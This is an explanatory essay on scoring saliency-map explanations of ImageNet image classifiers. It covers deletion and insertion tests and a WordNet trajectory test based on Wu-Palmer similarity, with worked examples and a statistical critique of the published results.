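# Scoring saliency explanations of image classifiers with class hierarchies instead of human annotation

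## Saliency maps, masking tests and the WordNet hierarchy

A saliency map, or heatmap, is a grid of scores laid over a photograph. Each score represents how much one pixel or region contributed to an image classifier's answer. People usually view the grid as a colour overlay, with red for high scores and blue for low ones. Many algorithms produce these maps, and their results for the same photograph often conflict, so anyone who wants to rely on a map needs a way to evaluate them.

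One way to check a saliency map is to have people outline the object in each photograph and see whether the highlighted area falls inside the outline. This takes a lot of labour, and it gives the wrong result when the classifier has relied on something outside the object. A smaller line of work, dating back to 2019, uses an existing hierarchy of class names instead of outlines. Researchers mask the pixels that a map ranks highest, or compute a map for a different class on the same photograph, and then use the hierarchy to judge how the classifier's answer or the map has changed. The hierarchy is usually WordNet, a database of English in which a tabby is a kind of cat and a cat is a kind of mammal.

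### What the classifier computes

The classifiers in question are mostly neural networks that learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The usual version has 1,000 classes. For each photograph the network computes one raw number per class, the logit, and a softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

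$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k},$$

and the class with the highest probability is the top-1 label.

Softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the other classes. Suppose a toy classifier has three classes, tabby cat, Siamese cat and bus, with logits 5, 3 and 1. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If only the Siamese logit changes, falling to 1, the probability of "tabby" rises to 0.965. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated artificial images to fit a class. They used logits instead of probabilities because an optimiser could raise a class's probability by pushing the other classes down. Many masking tests use probabilities, however, so a pixel can count in favour of "tabby" either because it raises the tabby logit or because it lowers the Siamese logit.

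### Seven ways to make a map

Seven methods recur in this literature. Five need access to the network's internals, and four of those are based on gradients. The simplest is the vanilla gradient of Simonyan and colleagues. It takes the derivative of the class's logit with respect to each pixel and keeps the largest absolute value among the colour channels. A high score means a small change to the pixel would change the logit a lot.

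In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) changed the backward pass that computes this derivative. Their networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. Their method, guided backpropagation, blocks the returning gradient at every ReLU where either that gradient or the forward input is negative. The resulting images are sharp but no longer show a true gradient.

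They also barely depend on the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found guided backpropagation's two maps nearly identical. Their own method, Grad-CAM, works at the last convolutional layer, where each feature map $A^k$ is a coarse grid that records where some visual pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class's logit over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

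$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

For VGG-16, Grad-CAM produces a 14 × 14 grid, which is then enlarged to cover the whole photograph. The maps are therefore coarse blobs, but they do move from the cat to the dog when the class being explained changes.

Integrated Gradients addresses a different weakness, which is that a plain gradient can be zero at a pixel that mattered because the network's output has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accumulate the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, usually a black image, to the photograph, and multiply them by each pixel's difference from its baseline value. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the network's output on the photograph and its output on the baseline.

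*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also preserves a total as it passes the output score back one layer at a time. In the basic rule, each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. The pixels end up with positive relevance (evidence for the class) or negative relevance (evidence against it).

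LIME and RISE need only the classifier's outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides the photograph into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greys out random subsets of them and records the output each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the altered images nearest the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the patch scores. A LIME map cannot be finer than its patches, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines the choice of patches as a separate problem.

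*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses random masks instead of patches. It darkens parts of the photograph with thousands of masks (8,000 for the ResNet-50 network), runs the classifier on each masked version and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the classifier gave to the class being explained. A pixel scores high if that probability tended to be high when the pixel was visible.

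### Faithfulness and plausibility

One might want a saliency map to show what the model used or to mark what a person would have marked. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the first "faithfulness" and the second "plausibility" in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language processing whose terms also apply to images.

A saliency map that looks right to a person may not be faithful to the model, and vice versa. In a well-known experiment, a network trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow, which appeared in the wolf photographs but not the husky ones. A map that highlights the snow looks absurd but is faithful to this network, whereas a plausible-looking map that traces the wolf is not. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier used the road as a cue for "car", comparing the map with a human-drawn box around the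 car would count a correct map as a failure.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

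The usual indirect test is to erase the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this test assumes some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. Images can easily violate it. If either ear of a cat is enough for the model to answer "cat", masking one ear doesn't change the answer, even though the model used both.

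Different indirect tests may also disagree. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion, which masks a patch of the image and measures the change in score, as their reference for faithfulness. Over 2,510 images, its rank correlation was 0.254 with Grad-CAM and 0.168 with guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful, which may be right, but 0.254 is weak agreement between two methods that supposedly describe the same thing. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

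### Deletion and insertion

The masking test that most later work builds on comes from the RISE paper. Petsiuk and colleagues call it deletion, and it runs as follows:

1. Record the probability of the predicted class on the intact photograph.
2. Set the $N$ pixels that the map ranks highest to zero (or some other constant).
3. Run the classifier again and record the probability of the same class.
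4. Repeat with the next $N$ pixels until none remain.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve (AUC).

If the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability collapses early and the area is small. So low is good. Here is a run in five steps of 20% each, with invented numbers for two maps of the same tabby cat:

| Pixels masked | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
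|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(tabby), map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| P(tabby), map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Each step contributes its width, 0.2, times the average of the probabilities at its two ends. For map A that makes

$$0.2 \times (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.14 + 0.055 + 0.02) = 0.253.$$

The same sum for map B comes to 0.551, so map A wins.

Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, restores the real pixels in order of importance, and again takes the area under the probability curve. With a good map, the probability of the class rises quickly, so a larger area is better.

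Petsiuk and colleagues fill the missing pixels with a plain color in the deletion test and with blur in the insertion test. Blur works poorly for deletion because a good classifier can often guess a small blurred region from its surroundings. A plain canvas works poorly for insertion because an oval patch of restored pixels on an empty background may look like a balloon. Both reasons are related to the main worry about masking, raised a year earlier by Sundararajan and colleagues, that the score may drop only because the network never saw such images in training.

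On ImageNet the RISE paper reports these areas, where "sliding window" means moving a 64 × 64 occluding square across the photograph:

| Test and network | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ResNet-50 | 0.1076 | 0.1217 | 0.1232 | 0.1421 |
| Deletion, VGG-16 | 0.0980 | 0.1014 | 0.1087 | 0.1158 |
| Insertion, ResNet-50 | 0.7267 | 0.6940 | 0.6766 | 0.6618 |
| Insertion, VGG-16 | 0.6663 | 0.6167 | 0.6149 | 0.5917 |

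RISE ranks first in every row, but this is less impressive because it builds its maps by darkening pixels and measuring the class probability, and the deletion test scores them in nearly the same way. Some of its leads are also small. On VGG-16 deletion, RISE beats LIME by 0.0034, and RISE's standard deviation over three runs is 0.0025.

Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values in the table are better for ResNet-50, the stronger classifier, but this is true only for insertion. On deletion, every method gets a lower, and so nominally better, area on VGG-16. Presumably a less confident classifier starts from a lower probability, which leaves a smaller area under the curve. Whatever the reason, deletion scores can rank maps of one model but are risky to compare across models.

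Deletion and insertion favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied how fine its maps were and found that sharper maps did better on deletion and coarser, more spread-out ones did better on insertion. It attributes the insertion result to spread-out maps restoring useful secondary information early on. The paper prefers deletion because the first masked images are still close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts far from it.

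### WordNet and the 1,000 classes

WordNet groups English words into synsets, sets of synonyms that stand for one concept. The word "crane" belongs to one synset for the bird and another for the machine. "Is a kind of" links connect the synsets, leading from Siamese cat to cat, then to mammal and animal.

ImageNet's makers organised its images by this structure. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that they filled 21,841 synsets with about 14.2 million photographs. The organisers of the yearly competition chose 1,000 classes from these synsets so that no class is an ancestor of another. Because "tabby cat" is a class, "cat" cannot be one, so a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes has no output for "cat", even though "cat" is above several of its outputs in WordNet.

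Every ImageNet class is a WordNet synset, so WordNet already lists its ancestors. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) compares each class's ancestors with a list of 55 broad concepts, such as plant, tool and vehicle, and attaches the matching concepts to every image of the class, so nobody has to look at the images again.

The classifier's training does not use the WordNet hierarchy. The target for each photograph is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for the other 999. Any two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, whether they stand for two kinds of cat or for a cat and a vehicle. Ghidini, Perotti and Schifanella (2019), in *Quantitative and Ontology-Based Comparison of Explanations for Image Classification*, object that this flattens the taxonomy, since people consider mistaking a Siamese cat for another breed a much smaller error than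 mistaking it for a vehicle.

The deletion test also treats all wrong classes alike, because it tracks only the probability of the original class. Suppose two saliency maps are each used to mask 40% of the tabby photograph. With the first map, the classifier gives 0.20 to tabby, 0.70 to Siamese cat and 0.01 to bus. With the second, it gives 0.20 to tabby, 0.01 to Siamese cat and 0.70 to bus. The deletion curve is at 0.20 in both cases. If the tabby probabilities also match at every other masking level, the two maps get the same area under the curve, even though at 40% masking the classifier predicts a cat with the first map and a bus with the second.

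Ghidini and colleagues therefore track the top-1 label instead of the probability. They measure how far the label has moved from the original with Wu-Palmer similarity, which scores how close two synsets are in WordNet. In their view, masking guided by a good map should quickly change the label to a distant one.

A longer drift may not always indicate a better map, though. The first map might pick out exactly the coat pattern that separates a tabby from a Siamese, and the drift would then be short because what remained was still plainly a cat. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that 15% to 21% of ImageNet's validation images show objects from more than one class, so once the cat is masked, the classifier may correctly name another object. Some classes also have more near neighbours than others. Dog breeds make up more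 than a tenth of the dataset, so the prediction for a dog photograph can move to many close classes, while the prediction for an object with few related classes has to move further, whatever the map looks like.

### Contrastive questions

Whether the coat pattern or the whole cat is the right thing to highlight depends on whether the question is "why tabby?" or the contrastive "why tabby rather than Siamese?". In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also distinguish questions about a single class ("why husky?") from questions about a group of classes ("why dog?"). Fur texture might be a good answer to "why husky and not shih-tzu?" but irrelevant to "why dog rather than cat?". They argue that most conventional saliency methods cannot take such questions as input, and that deletion and insertion could not check the answers anyway, because both follow the probability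 of one class and ignore how the remaining probability is distributed among the others. Grad-CAM took a step toward answering such questions in 2016. With the sign of the gradient reversed, it marks the regions whose removal would make the model more confident in the class, but it still considers one class at a time, with no named alternative.

### What "without human labels" means

Ghidini and colleagues describe their WordNet test as working "without a human in the loop". This is true in the limited sense that nobody draws outlines, places boxes or rates maps for the test, which saves work because ImageNet has no precise segmentations of its objects. But the test still relies on class labels and a hierarchy that people made.

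According to Kisel and colleagues, automated tools first assigned each photograph a label from the text around it on the web. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then saw the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia. They only had to confirm that the object was in the picture, and had no other labels to choose from.

WordNet's definitions do not always distinguish similar classes. It defines a tabby as "a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black" and a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat", and many cats fit both. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, on the training photographs of the tiger cat class, it labelled 57.2% of them tabby, 23.8% tiger and only 6.9% tiger cat. They consider 23.8% a fair estimate of the share of these photographs that show actual tigers. A change in prediction from tabby to tiger cat under masking may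 therefore be only a switch between two names for the same animal.

Tests differ in how much of this human material they use. Plain deletion, as Petsiuk and colleagues run it on ImageNet, needs only a photograph and the model's own top-1 label, so it works equally well when that label is wrong. The WordNet test of Ghidini and colleagues adds the hierarchy and also measures drift from the correct label, which the crowd workers confirmed. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using the correct label. They argue that a test of faithfulness should work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and that labels supplied by people pull the test towards what the model should have done. The model's top-1 label can easily replace the correct one, but the hierarchy is harder to remove because the test relies on it to place a Siamese cat nearer to a tabby than a bus is. There is no guarantee that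 the classifier arranges its classes in the same way.

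## Following the predicted label through WordNet as pixels are masked

The deletion test cannot distinguish a masked tabby that the classifier now calls a Siamese cat from one that it now calls a bus. Ghidini and colleagues presented a test that can at a machine-learning conference near Siena in September 2019. They kept the masking procedure of the deletion test and changed the measurement. For one photograph and one saliency map, their test runs as follows:

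1. Rank the pixels from highest to lowest according to the map.
2. Mask the top-ranked pixels and run the classifier on the result.
3. Take the top-1 label and compute its Wu-Palmer similarity to the photograph's correct label.
4. Mask more pixels and repeat.
5. Plot each label's semantic distance from the correct one on the horizontal axis and the percentage of masked pixels on the vertical axis. The resulting line is the trajectory.
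6. Take the area under the trajectory. A small area is good.

The amount of masking is on the vertical axis here, not the horizontal axis as in a deletion plot. With a good map, the label moves far away in WordNet after little masking, so the line runs almost flat along the bottom. With a poor map, the label stays where it was as more pixels are masked, so the line climbs steeply before it moves to the right.

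Ghidini and colleagues say that they follow the deletion approach, but they don't specify how many pixels they mask at each step or what colour replaces them. Both choices could matter, since *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the size of the masked units and the replacement strategy among the choices that affect masking tests. It also lists whether to follow the predicted class or the correct one. The WordNet test measures distance from the correct label, so if the classifier gets a photograph wrong before any pixels are masked, that photograph starts above zero on the horizontal axis.

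### Wu-Palmer similarity

The similarity score comes from *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, a 1994 paper by Wu and Palmer on machine translation of English verbs into Chinese. "Break" was hard to translate because Chinese uses different verbs for breaking a vase, a stick and a promise. They tried a commercial system, which translated the verb correctly in only 30 of 157 sentences. Wu and Palmer arranged verb concepts in hierarchies and measured how close two concepts were, so that their program could use a nearby Chinese verb when no exact match existed.

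For two concepts $a$ and $b$, the score is

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{2N_3}{N_1+N_2+2N_3}.$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of steps from $a$ and $b$ up to their lowest shared ancestor, and $N_3$ is the number of nodes from that ancestor to the top of the hierarchy, counting both ends. MetaCPAN's *WordNet::Similarity::wup*, the manual page of a Perl module, writes the same thing in terms of depth:

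$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(\text{shared ancestor})}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)},$$

where the top node has depth 1. Two identical concepts score 1. Dividing by the depths means that a single step counts for less far down the hierarchy, where the categories are narrow, than near the top.

Applying this to a tabby requires counting nodes in WordNet. NLTK, a Python library for language processing, documents the chain entity, physical entity, object, whole, living thing, organism, animal, chordate, vertebrate, mammal, placental, carnivore, which puts carnivore at depth 12. Below it come feline (13), cat (14) and domestic cat (15). The *house_cat* page of HyperDic, an online view of WordNet, lists both tabby and Siamese directly under domestic cat, so each has depth 16. The count agrees with NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, which gives dog and cat a similarity of 0.857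 with carnivore as the shared ancestor, matching $2 \times 12/(14+14)$.

The bus branches off much earlier. HyperDic's *bus* places it under public transport, and HyperDic's *public_transport* places that under conveyance. An NLTK listing reprinted in *Python自然语言处理学习笔记(13)*, a set of Chinese study notes, has conveyance at depth 7, below entity, physical entity, object, whole, artifact and instrumentality. Bus is therefore at depth 9, and the lowest ancestor it shares with a tabby is "whole", at depth 4. So

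$$\mathrm{sim}(\text{tabby},\text{Siamese})=\frac{2\times 15}{16+16}=0.94,\qquad \mathrm{sim}(\text{tabby},\text{bus})=\frac{2\times 4}{16+9}=0.32.$$

A WordNet node can have more than one parent. Domestic cat has the parents "cat" and "domestic animal", which is directly below "animal". Along this shorter path, domestic cat has depth 9 and tabby has depth 10. The similarity of tabby and bus becomes $8/(10+9)$, or 0.42, and that of tabby and Siamese becomes $18/20$, or 0.90.

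Software packages handle the two routes differently. Wn, another Python library, measures the shortest path from each concept to the shared ancestor, which gives 0.42 for tabby and bus. NLTK also gives 0.42 for that pair. For the two cats, NLTK picks the shared ancestor whose shortest route to the top is longest. Domestic cat has a short route, so NLTK passes over it in favour of the more general "cat" and returns $28/32$, or 0.875. Ghidini and colleagues call their measure "wup similarity", a name that both the Perl and Python versions use, but do not specify an implementation. All of these versions place the tabby far closer to the Siamese than to the bus, but the distance between the two breeds ranges from about 0.06 to 0.125 depending on the package.

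Two features of the score affect the test more than the choice of software does. First, the score gives all siblings the same similarity, so a tiger cat is as far from a tabby as a Siamese is, even though Kisel and colleagues found the tabby and tiger cat labels badly mixed up. Second, it depends on how finely WordNet's compilers divided each part of the hierarchy. The listing in the study notes puts car at depth 12 by its longer route, through motor vehicle, self-propelled vehicle and wheeled vehicle, while bus reaches conveyance in two steps. The similarity of car and bus is then $14/21$, or 0.67, against 0.857 for dog and cat. On this scale, confusing a car with a bus is a larger error than confusing a dog with a cat, though few people would rank them that way.

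### A good trajectory and a poor one

To illustrate how the area works, suppose the photograph shows a tabby and masking proceeds in steps of 20%. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include school bus, which is one level below bus, but not bus itself. The similarity of school bus to tabby is $8/26$, or 0.31. Distance here is one minus similarity, the simplest conversion.

| Pixels masked | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
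|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, good map | tabby | Siamese | school bus | school bus | school bus | school bus |
| Distance | 0 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Label, poor map | tabby | tabby | tabby | tabby | Siamese | school bus |
| Distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

Only changes of label add area. Each change contributes the distance moved times the average of the masked fractions before and after it. For the good map the label moves by 0.06 between 0% and 20%, and then by 0.63 between 20% and 40%:

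$$0.06\times 0.10+0.63\times 0.30=0.195.$$

For the poor map the same two moves come much later:

$$0.06\times 0.70+0.63\times 0.90=0.609.$$

The test also separates the pair of maps that plain deletion could not. Suppose the label stays at tabby for both maps up to 20% masking. With the first map, the label changes to Siamese at 40% and stays there until the image is blank, when it becomes school bus. With the second map, the label changes directly from tabby to school bus at 40%. The areas are 0.585 for the first map and 0.207 for the second, although the probability of "tabby" may have followed the same curve in both runs. Ghidini and colleagues set out to separate such maps, but the second map's better score doesn't necessarily make it the better map.

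### Where the area breaks down

Ghidini and colleagues say the area under a trajectory lies between 0 and 1, but it cannot reach 1 because Wu-Palmer similarity between nouns is never zero. According to MetaCPAN, any two concepts share at least the top node, which has depth 1. A label at depth 9 that shared only that node with a tabby would still have a similarity of $2/25$, or 0.08.

The real ceiling is lower than that. At 100% masking, every pixel has the same fill colour, so all photographs become the same blank rectangle and every trajectory ends at the same label, whichever map guided the masking. If the classifier labels that rectangle a school bus, no tabby trajectory that moves steadily outwards can have an area above 0.69. For photographs of a minibus, the ceiling is lower still, because school bus is much closer to the starting label. This makes little difference when all the photographs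 come from one class, but areas from different classes are on different scales, and anyone averaging them over all of ImageNet would need to rescale them first.

A worse difficulty arises when the label comes back. Nothing forces a masked photograph to drift steadily away from "tabby". The label might go from tabby to school bus at 20%, return to Siamese at 40% when the masking removes whatever looked like a bus, and settle on school bus at 60%. The trajectory then doubles back over itself, so there are several masking levels above one point on the horizontal axis, and "the area under the curve" has no single meaning. If the backward move counts as negative, the area is

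$$0.69\times 0.10-0.63\times 0.30+0.63\times 0.50=0.195,$$

the same as for the good map. If the backward move counts as positive, the area is 0.573, close to the poor map's 0.609. Ghidini and colleagues do not describe how they handle this case. With the negative convention an area can even fall below zero, if the label ends up closer to tabby than it had been along the way.

Turning the plot on its side would fix this. There is exactly one label at each masking level, so a plot of similarity against the fraction masked is always a proper curve, however much the label wanders. Write $A$ for the original area with backward moves subtracted, $s(y)$ for the similarity when a fraction $y$ of the pixels is masked, and $s_{\text{end}}$ for the similarity of the final label. Integration by parts gives

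$$\int_0^1 s(y)\,dy=s_{\text{end}}+A.$$

For the good map this is $0.31+0.195=0.505$. The two areas rank maps of the same photograph identically, since $s_{\text{end}}$ is the same for all of them. The upright area is the average similarity to the correct label over the whole run, and it would have been just as easy to use.

### Six methods on a thousand tabbies

Ghidini and colleagues ran the test on InceptionV3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They used all of the roughly 1,000 images labelled "tabby cat". ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so most of these probably came from the network's training data. For each image, they made a map with each of six explanation methods (LRP, vanilla gradient, guided backpropagation, RISE, Grad-CAM and LIME), which gave roughly 6,000 trajectories.

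They then summarised each method's thousand areas by the skewness of their distribution. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and it is positive when most values bunch together with a tail to the right.

| Method | Uses the network's internals? | Skewness of the areas |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | yes | 1.032 |
| Vanilla gradient | yes | 0.909 |
| Guided backpropagation | yes | 0.887 |
| RISE | no | 0.882 |
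| Grad-CAM | yes | 0.872 |
| LIME | no | 0.590 |

They consider the best method to be the one with a mean area close to zero, which they treat as equivalent to a high positive skewness. They conclude from the table that "model-aware" methods, which use the network's internals, find the pixels that matter to the classifier better than "model-agnostic" methods, which use only its outputs, and that LRP does particularly well. They recommend choosing between the two families based on whether fidelity to the model or ease of human interpretation matters more.

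Their argument for the design is practical, and it is stronger than their argument for these conclusions. They also scored maps against the outline of the object, but only on one ladybug photograph because they lacked outlines for others. The WordNet test needs no outlines, so they could run it on a whole class, and they point out that it could cover all of ImageNet if someone paid for the computation. The methods, the network and the data are all public.

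Scoring takes a substantial but not prohibitive amount of computation. At 100 masking steps per trajectory (an arbitrary but reasonable number), scoring six methods on 1,000 photographs takes 600,000 runs of the classifier. Scoring them on all 50,000 photographs in the validation set would take 30 million. For some methods, making the maps takes more computation than scoring them. With the 8,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used for ResNet-50, a RISE map takes eighty times as many runs to make as to score.

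### Skewness is not a stand-in for the mean

The table contains no means, and skewness cannot replace them. For areas $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with mean $\bar x$, the usual definition is

$$g=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^3}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^{3/2}}.$$

The skewness formula first subtracts the mean, so if a method got worse on every photograph and all its areas rose by 0.3, its skewness would stay the same. The formula also divides by the spread, so halving every area wouldn't change the skewness either.

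A hypothetical method that scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 on four photographs would have a poor mean of 0.675 but a skewness of 1.15, higher than LRP's. A second method that scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 would beat it on every photograph, with a mean of 0.175. But the second method's skewness would be −1.15, so a ranking by skewness would wrongly place the first method above it.

The substitution has some basis. Areas cannot be negative, so if a method's areas cluster near zero, any tail has to stretch to the right. Among distributions of similar shape, a lower mean tends to go with a higher skewness. For example, the beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, has a mean of 0.2 and a skewness of 0.83 with parameters 2 and 8, but a mean of 0.3 and a skewness of 0.48 with parameters 3 and 7. The relation can fail when the spread changes. Parameters 8 and 32 also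 give a mean of 0.2, but the values are less spread out and the skewness is 0.46, lower than that of the distribution with a mean of 0.3. Only the full distributions could show whether the thousand tabby areas have similar shapes for all six methods. Ghidini and colleagues write that the model-aware methods have means closer to zero, which may be true, but the published numbers do not establish it.

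The differences in the table are also small for a statistic this noisy. For 1,000 independent values from a normal distribution, the standard error of the skewness is about $\sqrt{6/1000}$, or 0.08. The areas are not normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide. The four methods in the middle of the table lie within 0.037 of each other. LRP's lead over vanilla gradient is 0.123, which would be about one standard error of the difference if the two samples were independent. LIME scores 0.28 below Grad-CAM, a difference that looks more reliable. All the methods explain the same photographs, so the samples are not independent, and small differences might be more reliable than these estimates imply. The paper doesn't report confidence intervals, which could be computed by resampling the photographs and recalculating all six values each time.

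Ghidini and colleagues observe that a trajectory also depends on how large the object is in the picture, since a cat that fills the frame takes more masking to hide than a small one in a corner. They answer that every method is tested on the same thousand photographs. This makes a comparison of means fair, but it is a weaker defence for skewness, because the mix of large and small cats shapes the distribution of areas for every method. The skewness values in the table may partly reflect a skewed distribution of cat sizes in ImageNet, which could be why four of the six are nearly equal. Subtracting one method's area from another's on each photograph, and then averaging the differences, would largely avoid the problem.

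Other masking scores have had similar problems. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied reliability measures from psychological testing to existing saliency metrics. They found that the metrics can be statistically unreliable from one saliency map to the next, so the resulting rankings of explanation methods can be untrustworthy. They also found that researchers calculate supposedly identical metrics in different ways, which significantly affects the scores. A new metric could have the same problems if its area is undefined and its step size is unstated.

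### Do the network's internals help?

Even if skewness did track quality, the table would only weakly support the claim that model-aware methods are better. Only two of the six methods are model-agnostic, and one of them, RISE, scores above Grad-CAM and only 0.005 below guided backpropagation. The average skewness is 0.925 for the four model-aware methods and 0.736 for the other two, but nearly all of that gap comes from LIME. Without LIME, the model-aware methods' apparent advantage comes mostly from LRP's lead.

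Petsiuk and colleagues had reported the opposite a year earlier, when RISE beat Grad-CAM on plain deletion and insertion. They didn't test LRP or the pixel-level gradient methods in that comparison, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. Together, the results suggest that access to the classifier's internals doesn't determine whether a method scores well.

Plain deletion and insertion favoured LRP, guided backpropagation and vanilla gradient on the ladybug photograph, but one photograph is not enough to support the claim. The segmentation scores on the same picture grouped LIME with Grad-CAM, one method from each family, as the closest to human perception, so the paper's own results don't match its division between the two families.

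The table divides more neatly by how fine the maps are. LRP, vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation, which score each pixel individually, take the first three places. RISE, Grad-CAM and LIME, which produce smooth blobs or whole patches, take the last three. *Making Sense of Dependence* found that the ordinary deletion test also favors sharp maps. Six methods in random order would produce this split one time in twenty, and the gap between third and fourth place is tiny, so this explanation is only a guess, though it fits all six rows and the authors' explanation does not. If the guess is right, the test may be rewarding the kind of damage that scattered masking does to an image as much as the accuracy of the map.

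LIME has an extra disadvantage because it gives all the pixels in a superpixel the same score, so its map doesn't determine the order in which to mask them. A run that masks a fixed number of pixels per step has to break those ties, and an arbitrary rule might split a superpixel that LIME scores as a unit.

The trajectory test explains only one class per photograph, so it does not penalise a method that marks the most prominent object whichever class it is explaining. Such a method can do well on the test, because hiding the cat will usually change the label whether or not the map had anything to do with "tabby". Ghidini and colleagues made maps of the ladybug photograph for four classes: ladybug, beetle, trolley and crab. LRP and vanilla gradient highlighted the ladybug for every class, and RISE's maps did not visibly differ between classes. Only the LIME and Grad-CAM maps changed sharply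 with the class, and those two methods rank lowest in the tabby table.

### One class and no random order

All the published areas come from a single class, tabby, which has unusually many close neighbours. ImageNet has four other kinds of domestic cat, and even the dogs are fairly close. Dalmatian, which sits directly under dog in WordNet, has a similarity to tabby of $24/31$, or 0.77. It is not known whether LRP would come first for buses or mushrooms, and the paper describes the extension to other classes as future work.

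The paper also doesn't test masking pixels in random order, so readers can't tell how much of a small area to credit to the map. Masking a random 40% of the pixels covers a cat in coloured specks, and a network that wasn't trained on such images may well change its label to something distant. If random order scored about as well as LRP, the differences in the table would be noise. Even last-placed LIME would have identified pixels that matter to the network if random order scored far worse. The experiment needs no new software and adds one set of trajectories to the existing six.

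The worry is reasonable, given the results from other tests. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recalls a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the highest-ranked features, retrained the model and found that several explanation methods did little better than random rankings. Stassin used dummy explanation methods to check how reliably existing metrics rank the real ones, and found limitations in the metrics. For the tabby photographs, a fixed disc in the middle of the frame would make a good dummy. People tend to centre their cats, so the disc would often cover the animal even though its position would not depend on the network.

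### From tabby to cat

In the last part of the paper, Ghidini and colleagues propose a different use for the hierarchy. The usual methods cannot explain why the classifier identifies something as a cat, because it has no output for "cat". Ghidini and colleagues suggest looking up the siblings of tabby in WordNet that are also ImageNet classes, such as tiger cat and Siamese cat, and explaining all of them at once. The explanation method would start from a multi-hot vector, with a 1 for every cat class and a 0 elsewhere, instead of a one-hot vector that selects "tabby", and should produce a map for the superclass.

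They ran no experiment on this, but for some methods the arithmetic is easy to follow. A gradient method that starts from the multi-hot vector computes the gradient of the summed logits, $\sum_{c\in G} S_c$, where $G$ is the set of cat classes. In Grad-CAM, the weights of the individual classes add up before the negative part disappears:

$$L^{G}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\Big(\sum_{c\in G}\alpha_k^{c}\Big)A^k\Big).$$

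Suppose one feature map responds to a mottled coat, which counts for tabby and against Siamese. Its two weights partly cancel, so the coat fades from the saliency map. A feature map that responds to pointed ears, which count for both breeds, becomes more prominent. This is roughly what one would want from an explanation of the label "cat". Adding up the finished Grad-CAM maps of the separate breeds would not have this effect, because Grad-CAM would already have removed the negative part of each map.

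With RISE, the natural choice is to add up probabilities. RISE weights its masks by the classifier's output probability, so the map for the summed probability of all cats is exactly the sum of the maps for the single breeds. When a mask hides the coat and the classifier switches from tabby to Siamese, the total for "cat" barely changes, so the coat loses its importance here too.

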